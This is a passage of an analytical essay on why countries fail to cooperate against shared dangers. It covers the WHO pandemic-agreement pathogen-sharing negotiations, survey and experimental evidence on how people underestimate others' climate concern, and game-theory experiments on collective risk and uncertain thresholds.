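1. A country finds a dangerous pathogen, identifies it and assesses the risk.
2. It notifies WHO.
3. It makes samples and the genetic sequence available through approved laboratories and databases. Each sample carries a permanent identifier, which also stays attached to any sequence made from it, so that others can trace where it came from and where it went.
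4. Scientists and companies use the material to develop tests, treatments and vaccines.
5. Manufacturers give WHO the agreed share of their products, and WHO distributes it to the countries that need it. They may also owe money, licences or technology.

Negotiators largely agree on the first three stages but not on whether they will be legally required, according to *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026), an account published by Third World Network, a non-profit sympathetic to developing countries. Developing countries first want to know what the system will give them in return.

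Timing explains much of the mistrust. A country shares the pathogen's genetic sequence in the first days of an outbreak, and because anyone with a copy can keep it, the country then has nothing left to bargain with. The vaccine arrives months later, when every government wants it and the richest can pay the most.

Indonesia stopped sharing samples of the H5N1 bird flu virus around the start of 2007, after learning that an Australian company had used an Indonesian strain to make a vaccine that Indonesia might not be able to afford. In November 2021, South African scientists quickly reported the Omicron variant, and dozens of governments responded by banning flights from southern Africa. Suerie Moon, a global health researcher at the Geneva Graduate Institute, told KBIA that lower-income countries now want "ironclad guarantees" that they will receive vaccines later if they share data now.

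Rich countries and manufacturers, for their part, fear that a company required to sign a contract before seeing a pathogen's genetic sequence would commit itself to donations, and possibly licences, before knowing whether it can make a product. Negotiating terms could also delay work by weeks at the start of an outbreak, when speed matters most. When the coronavirus genome was released in January 2020, vaccine developers did not have to sign a contract and began work within days.

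WHO already runs a similar exchange for influenza, which governments agreed to in 2011 after the dispute with Indonesia. Countries submit virus samples, and manufacturers that receive them promise a share of vaccines or other contributions. This shows such a bargain is possible, but it mainly covers physical samples of influenza viruses. For many newer vaccines, a company needs only the virus's sequence, which it can download without requesting a sample.

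### What the blocs disagree about

The main camps are an alliance of developing countries on one side and the European Union with other rich countries on the other. The 47-member Africa Group works closely with the Group for Equity, whose 33 members include Brazil, China, India, Indonesia and South Africa. Hindustan Times' *WHO’s pandemic pact paralysed over pathogen sharing*, citing Third World Network, lists Norway, Switzerland, the United Kingdom, Australia, Canada, Japan and South Korea alongside the EU.

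By July 2026 each camp had put forward a complete proposal. *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement* (Buder, 2026), an analysis for Germany's Konrad Adenauer Foundation, compares them.

| | Federated model (Africa Group) | Hybrid model (EU) |
|---|---|---|
| Samples and raw data | Stay under the control of countries or regional centres | Stay in existing laboratories and databases, under shared rules |
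| Access to sequences | Users register and accept a data agreement | Several routes, including open databases |
| Contracts with WHO | Manufacturers sign before they get the data | Duties depend on who the user is and what they want the data for |
| Main fear | Countries share first and get nothing back | Red tape slows research and drives users away |

Despite the public dispute over the two models, both include a laboratory network coordinated by WHO, recognised databases with common standards, permanent identifiers and legally binding contracts.

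#### Contracts

In December 2025 more than 80 developing countries submitted draft standard contracts that they want included in the annex, so that every manufacturer faces the same enforceable terms from the start. They also want manufacturers to pay a subscription, transfer technology and grant non-exclusive licences, which would let other companies make the same products. Guyana, speaking for several Caribbean states, argued that countries should not depend on improvised negotiations during a pandemic (Cullinan, 2026, *Developing Countries Unite Over Need For Binding Contracts With Pharma*).

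The EU's chief negotiator, Americo Zampetti, calls this a "transactional approach" and thinks it unlikely to work. The EU's objection is narrower than this suggests, since its own model includes binding contracts. Buder reports that the EU and other industrialised countries oppose imposing full obligations on every user from the first stage of research. They argue that a university laboratory or small company might never produce a vaccine and could not meet such obligations, and that strict terms would push companies to get their data elsewhere. They would rather have the annex set minimum requirements and let WHO negotiate individual contracts later.

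Indonesia replied that it is normal to want to know what each side has committed to. The developing countries have the stronger case on timing, since WHO would have little leverage over a company that already had everything it needed. But they would also need rich countries to accept the terms, because most of the large vaccine makers they want to bind are based there.

#### Anonymous access to sequences

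Developed countries have argued for open databases whose users do not have to identify themselves. Scientists often combine a virus's genetic data with other data, such as data on the human proteins it attaches to. A researcher at Germany's Leibniz Institute told KBIA that putting barriers around part of that data creates "a huge amount of friction".

Legal experts quoted by Muhoozi (2026), in *Legal experts reject WHO-proposed pathogen sharing model*, argue that anonymous access to pathogen sequences would make it hard to trace users and enforce benefit-sharing. They also see a security risk, since WHO would not know who had downloaded a dangerous pathogen's genetic sequence.

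Experience from the pandemic suggests that registration alone does little harm. Laboratories uploaded millions of coronavirus sequences to GISAID, a database that requires users to identify themselves and accept conditions. Some researchers complained about its limits on resharing data, but scientists still used it to track new variants almost in real time. However, the developing countries are asking for both registration and contracts with financial obligations, which are a much larger burden.

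Some rich countries also argue that registration is pointless because manufacturers can find sequences elsewhere. Pakistan, speaking for WHO's Eastern Mediterranean region, replied that finding data somewhere is not the same as having timely, lawful and traceable access to it (Cullinan, 2026, *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks*).

James Love, director of the non-profit Knowledge Ecology International, has proposed a compromise in which anyone could use the data freely, but a company would have to sign a contract with fair terms before selling the resulting product in a given country. Sangeeta Shashikant of Third World Network objects that WHO might end up pursuing a company years later, and the company could refuse. Love would presumably answer that a company cannot ignore the loss of a market. That threat works if countries with large markets enforce it, but a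 small, poor country that kept out the only vaccine in a pandemic would mostly hurt its own people.

#### Laboratories and the duty to report

The laboratory dispute is about who controls the physical samples. Under either model, a national laboratory might analyse a new virus and then send it to a more specialised one, after the two had signed an agreement on the sample's use, safe handling and further transfer. The Africa Group wants countries to keep control of samples and raw data because it gives them leverage. The EU wants to build on the laboratories and databases scientists already use, partly because this would increase participation.

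Negotiators also disagree about when a country must notify WHO of a dangerous pathogen. Many developed countries want notification within 24 hours of identifying a pathogen with pandemic potential. Under existing rules, the 24 hours begin only after a country has assessed the event as a possible international emergency. The EU worries that a government might find a dangerous pathogen and not report it because nobody is ill yet. Other governments reply that their scientists may find such pathogens in remote animal populations where they threaten nobody, and that governments should assess the risk before notifying WHO.

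The meaning of "pandemic potential" matters for the same reason. Ramakrishnan quotes a developing-country delegate as saying that, in September, some developed countries wanted access to pathogens that could cause a smaller international emergency, but would not promise a share of products unless the emergency became a pandemic. Another developing-country delegate said that without early contracts and benefits, developing countries could not accept a duty to share pathogens.

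### The missed deadline and the talks since

The assembly had told negotiators to finish the annex by May 2026, but their last session before that deadline ended without a text. In WHO's statement, reproduced in Africa Global Village's *WHO Member States agree to extend negotiations*, Tedros saw "real progress" and the Brazilian co-chair, Tovar da Silva Nunes, admitted that "we are not there yet". On 22 May the assembly extended the deadline to May 2027. It also expressly told negotiators to develop legally binding contracts between users and WHO, which was a gain for developing countries, though the content of those contracts is still undecided. If negotiators finish sooner, the assembly could hold a special session as early as the end of 2026, but Buder reports that people close to the talks thought this unlikely.

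Negotiators met for two weeks in July and discussed the two models without choosing between them. Hindustan Times' *No consensus among WHO member states on pathogen Access and Benefit Sharing* identifies contracts, laboratory networks and the definition of benefits as the main subjects. At the September session, negotiators agreed in principle to identify pandemic pathogens through both a list and a risk assessment, but had not yet written the list or the criteria. Delegates told Third World Network that the mood was calm and that they saw no reason to rush, given the stakes. Moon was gloomier, describing the agreement as "in a state of continued limbo". Patnaik (2026) complains in *Sovereign Control Over Pathogen Information* that the organisers kept the press out entirely, which makes it hard for outsiders to decide between these accounts.

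Later that month, heads of state and government at the United Nations adopted a declaration that welcomed the Pandemic Agreement and called for the annex to be finished. At the opening of the November session, the Africa Group repeated that access and benefit-sharing are "two inseparable pillars" and asked delegates to discuss its federated model. The session ended on 13 November, again without a final text. According to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026), governments made progress in the talks and still aim for May 2027. WHO had also reported progress in July and September. Formal rounds resume in January, February and March.

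### Sixty ratifications and an absent superpower

Countries cannot sign the Pandemic Agreement until the assembly has adopted the annex. The agreement then takes effect 30 days after 60 countries ratify it, according to LiFO's *Ο κόσμος «απροετοίμαστος» για την επόμενη πανδημία*, a Greek article based on Guardian reporting. Zampetti complains that the annex is holding the main agreement "hostage". However, tying the two together gives developing countries some protection, because rich countries would have less reason to settle the part that requires the most from them if they could ratify the rest first.

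Sixty countries, fewer than a third of WHO's more than 190 members, could bring the agreement into force, even if none of them had a major vaccine industry. Under the definition used here, a coordinated response requires the main actors to take part, and one of them has already left.

On his first day back in office, President Trump ordered the United States, then WHO's largest funder, to leave the organization. The American government says the withdrawal took effect on 22 January 2026. The United States also rejected the 2024 amendments to the International Health Regulations, so the new "pandemic emergency" alert does not apply to it. Argentina, which stayed in the Paris Agreement, announced that it would also leave WHO.

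American manufacturers could still sign contracts with WHO, because the companies themselves would be the parties. But the American government could order the doses first or block their export, and as a non-member it would have made no promise not to do either.

The United States is also signing health aid agreements with individual countries. Under some of these, countries provide pathogen data in exchange for aid. Moon compares these deals to termites in a house that is still being built. A poor country may prefer aid this year to a share of vaccines in a pandemic that might come in twenty years. But if enough countries supply pathogen data this way, developing countries as a group lose the leverage that their federated model depends on.

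### Two new outbreaks in 2026

While governments negotiated, a hantavirus outbreak occurred early in 2026, and an Ebola epidemic in the Democratic Republic of Congo began by May and was still going on in November. Cullinan (2026), in *As Pandemic Talks Resume, EU Diplomat Sharply Criticises ‘Ideological Polarisation’*, calls the epidemic the fastest Ebola outbreak in the world. Tedros cited both outbreaks in his appeal to the November session, according to Mediafax's Romanian report *Șeful OMS cere măsuri urgente după noile focare de virusuri mortale*.

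WHO and national health authorities could respond to Ebola without the Pandemic Agreement because the International Health Regulations already cover reporting and emergency alerts. But they had no agreed claim on new vaccines and treatments. The agreement might not have given them one even if it had been in force, because its 20% share applies only in a pandemic emergency and neither outbreak was a pandemic. Rich countries have not yet accepted a fixed share for smaller emergencies. African governments insist on one partly because they face outbreaks like Ebola far more often than pandemics.

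The outbreaks do not seem to have brought the two sides closer to agreement. Negotiators failed to finish in May, while WHO was organising its response to Ebola, and again in November, during the same epidemic. Each side cited the danger as a reason for the other to compromise.

### Slow treaty or failed response

Nearly five years have passed since governments decided to negotiate, which is not unusual for a treaty. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea took nine years to negotiate and another twelve to enter into force. Pandemic negotiators also had to work through wars and the American departure from WHO. Small countries needed time to catch up, because some African governments sent one or two negotiators while others sent more than twenty. Anne-Claire Amprou, a French diplomat, co-chaired the final stage of the main talks and is joining the leadership of the annex negotiations. In Health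 Policy Watch's *Pandemic Agreement Negotiator Warns Against Losing Momentum* (2026), she says that a less ambitious agreement is better than none, because governments can build on it later.

The pandemic treaty compares less well with the only earlier treaty of this kind that WHO's members had adopted, on tobacco control. They began formal negotiations on that treaty in October 2000 and adopted it in May 2003, and it took effect in February 2005. The whole process took less than five years, although members did not have to settle who would get scarce vaccines in an emergency.

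Johnson Sirleaf and Clark called the missed May 2026 deadline deeply disappointing and warned that the world would be largely unprepared if a new pathogen appeared today. In November, Tedros told delegates that the real deadline was the next pandemic. Amprou thinks long talks are risky because the diplomats and health experts who began them move on. Alexandra Phelan, a health law expert at Johns Hopkins University, believes both sides are still negotiating in good faith but worries that this will not last.

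Developing countries can reasonably defend their part in the delay. They gave up their samples and data in the last pandemic and waited for vaccines, so a quick agreement without guarantees could legally commit them to doing the same again. For them, more months of talks may be worth the risk, but that risk falls on everyone and grows with each year the annex remains unfinished.

What governments have left undone is therefore stronger evidence of failure than the length of the talks, which is weak evidence by itself. By 2025 they had settled many of the easier duties but postponed the exchange of pathogens for vaccines, the problem that had divided them most during the pandemic. They all say they want that exchange, and their leaders said so again together at the United Nations in September. They disagree about who takes the first risk and who pays. More publicity about the danger would do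 little to settle that disagreement, which belongs to the third and fourth of the five steps.

If negotiators meet their May 2027 target and countries ratify as quickly as they did with the tobacco treaty, the agreement will take effect in early 2029, nine years after WHO raised the alarm.

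## Whether people knew that others were worried too

The two cases test the fire-alarm explanation only if both dangers were common knowledge. For climate change, researchers can check this by asking people for their own views and their guesses about everyone else's. For COVID-19, the best evidence is what governments announced and what people could see for themselves.

### What people guess about each other's climate views

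The largest survey was part of the Gallup World Poll of 2021 and 2022. Interviewers spoke to nearly 130,000 people in 125 countries, which together produce 96% of the world's greenhouse gas emissions. They asked whether people would give 1% of their household income every month to fight global warming, and 69% said yes. They also asked people to guess how many out of 100 others in their country would be willing to pay this. The average guess was 43 overall, and in all 125 countries the average guess was below the true figure for that country.

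Americans make the same mistake about climate policy. *Americans experience a false social reality by underestimating popular climate policy support* (Sparkman, Geiger and Weber, 2022) reports a survey of 6,119 people, 80 to 90% of whom underestimated how many Americans supported major climate policies or worried about climate change. The finding about worry is the most relevant here, because Yudkowsky's argument is about whether people feel free to show alarm. Most of the other survey questions are about money or policy.

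People may say they would give up 1% of their income without meaning it, so the guess of 43% may be a fair estimate of how many would really pay. *Misperceived Social Norms and Willingness to Act Against Climate Change* (Andre, Boneva and colleagues, 2024), the American study that inspired the global survey, took account of this possibility by offering participants money for correctly guessing what others had *said*. Anyone who expected exaggeration therefore had a reason to guess high, but the guesses were still too low. The researchers also had people divide $450 between themselves and a climate charity, and asked a separate group to guess the average donation. The average guess was $128, and the true figure was $225. Even this result is not fully convincing, because the researchers paid out the choices of only 25 participants, picked at random.

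The pattern looks different in Germany. *Information on public opinion has lasting effects on second-order climate beliefs*, published by Barnfield, Szewach and colleagues in early 2026, reports a survey from the weeks around the 2021 federal election. Germans slightly underestimated support for a tax on aviation fuel but overestimated support for two more demanding policies.

| Question | Where | Share who agreed | Typical guess |
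|---|---|---|---|
| Would give 1% of household income | 125 countries | 69% | 43% |
| People should try to fight global warming | United States | 79% | 61% |
| Tax fossil fuel companies on carbon | United States | 67% | 37% |
| Tax aviation fuel | Germany | 60% | 53% |
| Tax all goods and services by their emissions | Germany | 41% | 47% |
| Ban new petrol and diesel cars by 2030 | Germany | 28% | 33% |

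The German guesses are medians and the others are averages.

The German data also show how much wording matters. In one poll, 90% of Germans said that human activity contributes to global warming, but when Barnfield and colleagues asked whether it was the primary cause, only 65% agreed. A guess that 65% of Germans blame human activity would therefore be far too low by the first question and exactly right by the second. Wording cannot explain the global result, because the interviewers asked about the same 1% contribution both times, but it makes the exact size of any gap less meaningful.

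Nobody has a good explanation for why people guess so low. Landgren, Nagpal and colleagues (2026), in *Can homophily explain public underestimation of climate policy support?*, used computer models of social networks to test whether the cause could be that opponents of climate policy mostly talk to each other. Supporters also tend to mix with each other, which should lead them to overestimate support, and the models reproduced the American pattern only when supporters spent disproportionate time with opponents. People's tendency to guess closer to half when unsure of a percentage would not by itself turn a true figure of 67% into a guess of 37%. Media coverage biased against climate policy would produce the right pattern, but Landgren and colleagues call the evidence for such a bias mixed.

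Nearly everyone has heard of climate change, but in most countries people misjudge how willing others are to act on it, so this willingness is not common knowledge.

### Whether politicians misjudge the public too

Politicians have good reason to know what voters think, and they employ staff to find out. *Beliefs about Climate Beliefs* (Mildenberger and Tingley, 2017) reports a 2016 survey of about a hundred senior and policy staff in the US Congress. Both those who favoured regulating carbon dioxide as a pollutant and those who opposed it underestimated how many Americans wanted this. The result comes from one question and a small sample, but the paper also cites an Australian survey in which most federal politicians thought they cared more about the climate than their voters did.

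In surveys from 2014 and 2015, Americans and Chinese people also underestimated how many people in each other's countries held pro-climate views. Respondents tended to assume that others agreed with them, so those who rejected climate science made the lowest guesses.

These errors could weaken a treaty. A government that thinks its voters don't care will offer little, and it will be slow to trust another government whose public seems indifferent. A lack of common knowledge could therefore still hold governments back indirectly, even though their delegates approve the IPCC's findings together. How much this explains depends on whether people behave differently once they learn that others are worried too.

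### What happened when researchers told people the truth

In the global survey, for each extra percentage point of people someone guessed were willing to pay, their own chance of being willing was 0.46 points higher. If the guesses caused the willingness, closing the 26-point gap would raise willingness by about 12 points. But people tend to assume that others are like them, so their own willingness may partly explain their higher guesses.

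Experiments can test whether learning what others do and think changes people's behaviour by giving the true figures to participants chosen at random. Andre and colleagues ran such an experiment with 6,000 Americans in April 2021. Participants who learned that 62% of Americans try to fight global warming gave $12 more to a climate charity than a control group, an increase of 4.7%. Those who learned that 79% think Americans *should* try gave $16 more, or 6.3%. Both groups also became significantly more supportive of policies such as a carbon tax and subsidies for green energy. The effects were larger among people sceptical of climate change. Learning the 62% figure raised donations by $39 among those who did not believe that humans cause it, although this result comes from an exploratory analysis.

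Participants read the figures and made these choices in the same online session, so the effect had no time to fade. Mildenberger and Tingley also found a small immediate effect when they told some Americans that 98% of Chinese people believe global warming is happening. Average support for the 2014 US-China climate accord rose by 0.35 points on a scale from 0 to 10.

Barnfield and colleagues tested whether the effects of showing people poll results on climate change lasted two weeks. They registered their analysis in advance, surveyed 2,801 Germans and showed half of them a page of poll results. About 2,000 people returned for a second survey two weeks later. Those who had seen the polls still estimated public support for climate policies 2 to 3 points higher than the control group did. Among people whose first guesses had been lowest, the effect was about 8 points for a carbon tax. But participants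 who saw the polls were no more likely to support any of the policies themselves or to plan to fly less, either immediately or two weeks later. They were initially more confident that parliament would act on climate change, but that effect was gone by the second survey.

Most people's guesses in Germany needed little correction, so an effect was hard to find there. But the information did not change the views of the most pessimistic guessers either. In an experiment published in 2025, researchers tried a similar message in 11 countries. People in all of them underestimated others' pro-climate views, and correcting the mistake did little. The clearest hint of an effect was that people became slightly more willing to voice their opinion.

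That hint fits Yudkowsky's theory better than the donations do, because an alarm that removes embarrassment should first change what people are willing to say in front of others. Barnfield and colleagues cite an earlier American experiment in which psychology students became more willing to discuss climate change after researchers led them to believe their peers shared their concern. The evidence that such information changes what people say is somewhat better than the evidence that it lastingly changes what they support.

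However, none of these experiments created common knowledge. Each participant read a number alone on a screen, like the private letter from the town council in the earlier example, and had no reason to think that their neighbours had read it too. A public event, like the announcement at the street party, might do more, and no survey experiment can easily rule that out.

The last two rows of the table give a stronger reason for doubt. Most Germans want their government to do more about the climate, but only 41% supported a tax on all goods and services according to their emissions, and only 28% supported a ban on new petrol and diesel cars. Neither of these costly measures had a majority, even a hidden one. Because Germans slightly overestimated support for both, making people's true opinions common knowledge would, if anything, have shown supporters that they had fewer allies than they thought.

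### What everyone could see in March 2020

In early 2020, some people knew more than others about the danger of COVID-19, and some of that knowledge was private. On 7 February, President Trump told the journalist Bob Woodward in a recorded call that the virus was deadlier than flu, while publicly saying it was under control. People who were worried that month could feel foolish for stocking up on food or cancelling a trip.

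Within about two weeks in March 2020, it became clear to people that others were worried about COVID-19 too. After WHO called the outbreak a pandemic, one leader after another announced a lockdown on live television. About 27 million people in Britain watched Boris Johnson's announcement on 23 March, knowing that much of the country was watching too. By early April, governments had closed schools to about nine in ten of the world's pupils. Someone who looked out at an empty street could see that the neighbours had heard the news, and the neighbours could see the same. People also helped make their concern common knowledge while staying at home, by singing to each other from balconies in Italy and applauding health workers from their doorsteps on Thursday evenings in Britain.

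On 26 March 2020, the leaders of the G20 met by video and jointly promised to do "whatever it takes" to overcome the pandemic. They also said that emergency trade restrictions should be targeted, proportionate, transparent and temporary. A few national leaders elsewhere still dismissed the virus, and Jair Bolsonaro of Brazil, a G20 member, had compared it to a "little flu" two days earlier. But after the meeting, every major government had heard the others call the pandemic an emergency. Restrictions on medical exports were nevertheless widespread a month later.

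### What people never agreed on

The existence of the emergency was common knowledge, but many facts about it were not. Grace has good reason to doubt that people ever agreed on how much caution the virus called for. By the summer of 2020, most Democrats in the United States called the virus a major threat to public health, while fewer than half of Republicans did.

Official advice also changed. American health officials told the public in February not to buy masks, then recommended face coverings in early April. WHO did not advise governments to encourage general mask-wearing until June. Sweden kept its primary schools open while most of Europe closed them, and researchers still argue about which closures did more good than harm.

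The origin of the virus is also still disputed. An expert group advising WHO concluded in June 2025 that most of the available evidence pointed to spread from animals. It could not rule out a laboratory leak, partly because China had not provided information the group had requested. The CIA leans towards a laboratory origin, with low confidence. The dispute makes joint prevention harder, because a government that blames the animal trade will want different rules from one that blames *gain-of-function research*, meaning experiments that give a pathogen new or stronger abilities.

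These disagreements explain some failures of the response, such as conflicting rules on masks and schools, but they don't explain the failures over supplies well. Governments that held back masks and ventilators wanted them badly and knew that everyone else did too. The same applies to the advance orders for vaccines. Common knowledge may even have made matters worse here, because a government that knows others are about to buy has a reason to buy first.

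### Negotiators in the same room

The surveys measure what ordinary people believe, but a few hundred delegates negotiate the treaties, and they meet repeatedly and hear one another speak. In Antalya, the EU and the Arab Group already knew each other's views on fossil fuels. In the talks on the PABS annex, both camps accept that another pandemic is coming, and each has read the other's proposal. Neither set of talks has produced an agreement on the main text.

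Delegates do exaggerate their demands and hide what they would finally accept, so each side can misjudge how far the other will go. But this uncertainty is about the terms of a deal, and no plausible level of alarm would remove it. A delegate who is thoroughly frightened of the next pandemic still has a reason to conceal how much their government would concede. Mildenberger and Tingley had no data on treaty negotiators, and few researchers can get such people to fill in a questionnaire.

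COVID-19 is therefore a clearer test of the fire-alarm explanation than climate change, at least for 2020 and 2021. The public and governments saw the danger at the same time, and governments still competed for supplies. The treaty talks since then are slightly weaker evidence, because most voters see the next pandemic as only a forecast and have turned their attention to other things.

One can still argue that the public has never had an alarm about climate change that showed people others were worried too, and that politicians promise little because they underestimate their voters' concern. In most countries, the surveys support the first claim. The experiments give only modest support to the idea that correcting people's beliefs about each other would change much, and the argument does not explain why delegates who know each other's positions still fail to agree.

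## Why countries that agree on a danger still hold back: games and experiments

Delegates who know each other's positions can still fail to agree when each country does better by leaving the work to the others. Economists study this problem with games, in which they list what each party gains or loses from every combination of choices and work out what a self-interested party would do. Real governments are less consistent than the parties in these games, but economists can assume in a game that everyone knows all the facts and knows that the others know them. Any failure to cooperate in such a game must have a cause other than missing information.

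### Ten countries that could cut emissions

Suppose ten countries can each cut their emissions at a cost of 5. Each cut gives every country, including the one that makes it, a benefit of 1. If all ten cut, each receives 10 and pays 5, for a net gain of 5. If none cut, each gets 0.

If one country stops cutting while the other nine continue, it still receives 9 from their cuts and spends nothing, so it gains 9 instead of 5. The advantage of quitting is the same however many others cut, because a country that cuts always spends 5 to get 1 back. This is a *prisoner's dilemma*, in which each party does better by holding back, whatever the others do, but all do better if everyone contributes than if no one does.

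Making these figures common knowledge does not remove the incentive to quit. If all ten governments heard the figures together, each would learn that the others also prefer general cuts to general inaction. But even a government certain that the other nine would cut would still gain 4 by quitting.

The dilemma disappears if cutting costs less than 1, because each country then comes out ahead by making its own cuts. Cheap solar power has had roughly this effect for part of the world's electricity.

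### Adding a catastrophe

Suppose the climate also has a tipping point, which the world will cross unless all ten countries cut emissions, and each country loses 20 if it does. A country that stays in the agreement still gains 5, but one that quits gets 9 − 20, or −11, so no country wants to quit.

But universal inaction is also stable, because if the others do nothing, the catastrophe will happen anyway, and a country that cuts emissions alone only adds to its losses. This is an *assurance game*, in which each party wants to contribute if, and only if, it expects enough others to do so.

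The outcome of an assurance game depends on what each country expects the others to do. A country that cuts ends up 16 better off if the other nine all cut, and 4 worse off if any of them doesn't, so it should cut if it sees more than a 20% chance that all nine will. If the other governments decide independently, each of them must be about 84% likely to cut for that chance to reach 20%. Yudkowsky's alarm could make a difference, because a government that is willing to act but doubts whether the others take the danger seriously might change its mind after a public event that all of them saw.

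### When nobody knows how much is enough

*Threshold uncertainty* means not knowing how much joint effort is needed to avoid a catastrophe, as when scientists cannot say exactly how much the world must cut emissions to avoid a tipping point. In the example, suppose the required number of countries is equally likely to be anything from one to ten. If all ten cut, they are safe. If one quits, the remaining nine are enough unless the required number is exactly ten, which has a 10% chance. The quitter's expected loss is therefore 2, and quitting yields 9 − 2 = 7, so a country again does better by holding back.

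The table shows what one country gets on average in each version of the game.

| | All ten cut | It quits, nine cut | Nobody cuts | It cuts alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No catastrophe | 5 | 9 | 0 | −4 |
| Catastrophe unless all ten cut | 5 | −11 | −20 | −24 |
| Required number could be one to ten | 5 | 7 | −20 | −22 |

With an unknown threshold, each additional cut makes the catastrophe 10 percentage points less likely, which is worth 2 to the country that makes the cut. The country also gets the ordinary benefit of 1, so it gains 3 at a cost of 5. If all ten governments decide not to cut for this reason, they know in advance that the catastrophe is certain.

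Whether quitting is the better choice depends on how wide the uncertainty is. If scientists could show that the required number was at least seven, a lone quitter would face a 25% chance of catastrophe and get only 4, so staying in would be better. Quitting would be better again if they could show only that the number was at least five.

The size of the catastrophe also matters. If each country stood to lose more than 40, every country would cut out of self-interest, even if the number of countries needed to prevent the catastrophe could be anywhere from one to ten. An uncertain threshold therefore prevents cooperation only if governments think the loss is small enough to risk.

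### The collective-risk experiments

Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues (2008), in *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change*, tested whether people would pay to avoid a shared loss. They put students in groups of six and gave each student €40. In each of ten rounds, every player could pay €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund. If the fund reached €120, an average of €2 per player per round, everyone kept the money they had left. If it fell short, they lost that money with a probability the researchers announced beforehand.

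Ten groups played at each level of risk. At 90% risk, five groups reached the target, and the others missed it narrowly. At 50%, one group succeeded, and at 10%, none did.

The failures at 10% risk are consistent with rational play. A player who paid a fair share of €20 kept €20, while one in a group that paid nothing kept €36 on average. At 50%, both strategies left an average of €20. At 90%, paying nothing left only €4 on average, so this is the only condition in which groups failed to get something clearly in their interest. The players knew the target and the risk and could see what the others had paid, but they could not talk to each other.

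In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012), the economists Barrett and Dannenberg let players communicate, as negotiators do. They recruited 400 students in Magdeburg, Germany, and divided them into groups of ten. Each player could buy up to ten chips at €0.10 and another ten at €1. Every chip paid each of the ten members €0.05, like the ordinary benefit of cutting emissions. If the group bought fewer chips than the threshold, each member lost about €15. Before buying, everyone proposed a group total and pledged a personal contribution. The whole group saw the proposals and pledges, but they were not binding.

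When players knew the threshold was 150 chips, eight of ten groups reached it. The other two each failed because one player gave far less than promised, which shows how fragile an assurance game can be. When players knew the threshold but not the size of the loss, which could be anything from €10 to €20, all ten groups reached it.

Cooperation collapsed when the threshold could lie anywhere between 100 and 200 chips. Twenty groups played with an uncertain threshold, and ten of them also didn't know the size of the loss. Sixteen groups bought so few chips that the loss was certain. The other four still faced at least an 80% chance of the loss, and all four suffered it.

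Players were also less likely to keep their pledges when only the threshold was uncertain. They proposed a higher group total than players who knew the threshold, an average of 166 chips instead of 152, but contributed only 77. Of these players, 82% gave less than they had pledged, while 98% of those who knew the threshold gave at least what they had pledged.

### How precise the science would have to be

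The theory predicts that cooperation should break down when the range in which the threshold could lie is wider than about 15.8 chips. An expensive chip costs €1 and returns €0.05 to its buyer, so it is worth buying only if it reduces the buyer's expected loss by at least €0.95. With a range of ten chips, each additional chip lowers the chance of losing €15 by 10 percentage points, which is worth €1.50. With a range of 20 chips, it is worth only €0.75.

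In *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2014) tested this with five ranges, all centred on 150.

| Possible thresholds | Groups that made themselves completely safe | Players who gave at least what they pledged |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145–155 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140–160 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135–165 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
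| 100–200 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

The other six groups in the 145–155 range still had at least a 30% chance of avoiding the loss. The first and last rows match the 2012 results exactly and probably come from the same sessions, so the new evidence is in the three rows between them. Each row has only ten groups, but behaviour differed sharply between the two sides of the predicted line.

Climate scientists' estimates are far less precise than that. Barrett and Dannenberg cite research that puts a critical threshold for the polar ice sheets between 350 and 550 parts per million of atmospheric CO2. The concentration is now around 430, already within that range. Signs that a tipping point is close might narrow the uncertainty, but they might also be wrong, or come too late for emissions cuts to help.

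People still seem to contribute more when a threshold is uncertain than when there is none. Barrett and Dannenberg also ran an experiment comparing "gradual" with "dangerous" climate change. Holding back was in each player's own interest in both versions. Players contributed more in the dangerous version, but not enough to avoid catastrophe. Other researchers found that groups did particularly badly when players did not know how likely each possible threshold was. Groups did better if some members signalled early that they would contribute and share the burden fairly.

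### Newer versions of the experiments

Later results for the collective-risk game have been more encouraging. *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation* (2018) reports a rerun of Milinski and colleagues' 90% condition, along with sessions in which players started with different amounts, from €20 to €60. All groups reached the target, with equal or unequal starting amounts. But poorer players gave a larger share of their money than richer ones, so the cost was not divided fairly.

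*Co-evolution of behaviour and beliefs in social dilemmas* (2024) describes how researchers in Spain extended the game to 28 days, with one round a day. Each day, six players received 100 points each and had to spend 300 between them to avert a possible loss. In the 2018 version, a higher risk led to stronger norms of contributing, and those norms eroded more slowly when the risk changed. This suggests that people who meet repeatedly, as negotiators do, can form habits of cooperation.

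In *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* (2020), groups also did better when players could tell each other how they felt and what they expected. Committed free riders did not change their behaviour. Communication mainly helped cooperative players keep contributing after the group had fallen behind.

The players in these experiments knew the thresholds. The results suggest that the 2008 success rate of one half somewhat understates how often groups succeed in an assurance game, but the experiments do not test the harder problem of an unknown threshold.

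### What students can show about governments

Experiments in which students play for about €30 cannot show how likely governments are to avoid a tipping point, but they are better evidence about what makes groups fail. The 2012 players came from the same student population and faced the same costs, but groups usually succeeded when they knew the threshold and always failed when they did not. Selfish personalities or a poor understanding of the game cannot easily explain that difference.

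The experiments also test the fire-alarm explanation more cleanly than climate change or COVID-19 can. All players received the same instructions and saw everyone's pledges, so the danger was as close to common knowledge as researchers can make it, and nobody had to fear looking foolish for taking it seriously. Most groups averted the danger when they knew the threshold. Even with this common knowledge, no group did when the threshold was very uncertain.

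Governments have an easier task than the students in some ways, because they negotiate for decades, can respond to a partner that cheats, and can trade a concession on climate for one on something else. But countries differ far more in wealth and vulnerability than ten students with €11 each. The students also bore the loss themselves within the hour, while the people who pay for emissions cuts will not live to see most of the benefit.

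In 2012, Barrett and Dannenberg suggested that countries might miss even the weak pledges they had made for 2020 after the Copenhagen summit. The European Union and the United States both met theirs, although the pandemic lowered American emissions that year. The students in the experiment were anonymous and could break a promise without penalty, while governments make theirs in public and often avoid embarrassment by promising little, as Rogelj's account of current targets suggests. The experiment correctly predicted that countries would do too little, but was less accurate about how they would fall short.

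### Treaties that nobody can enforce

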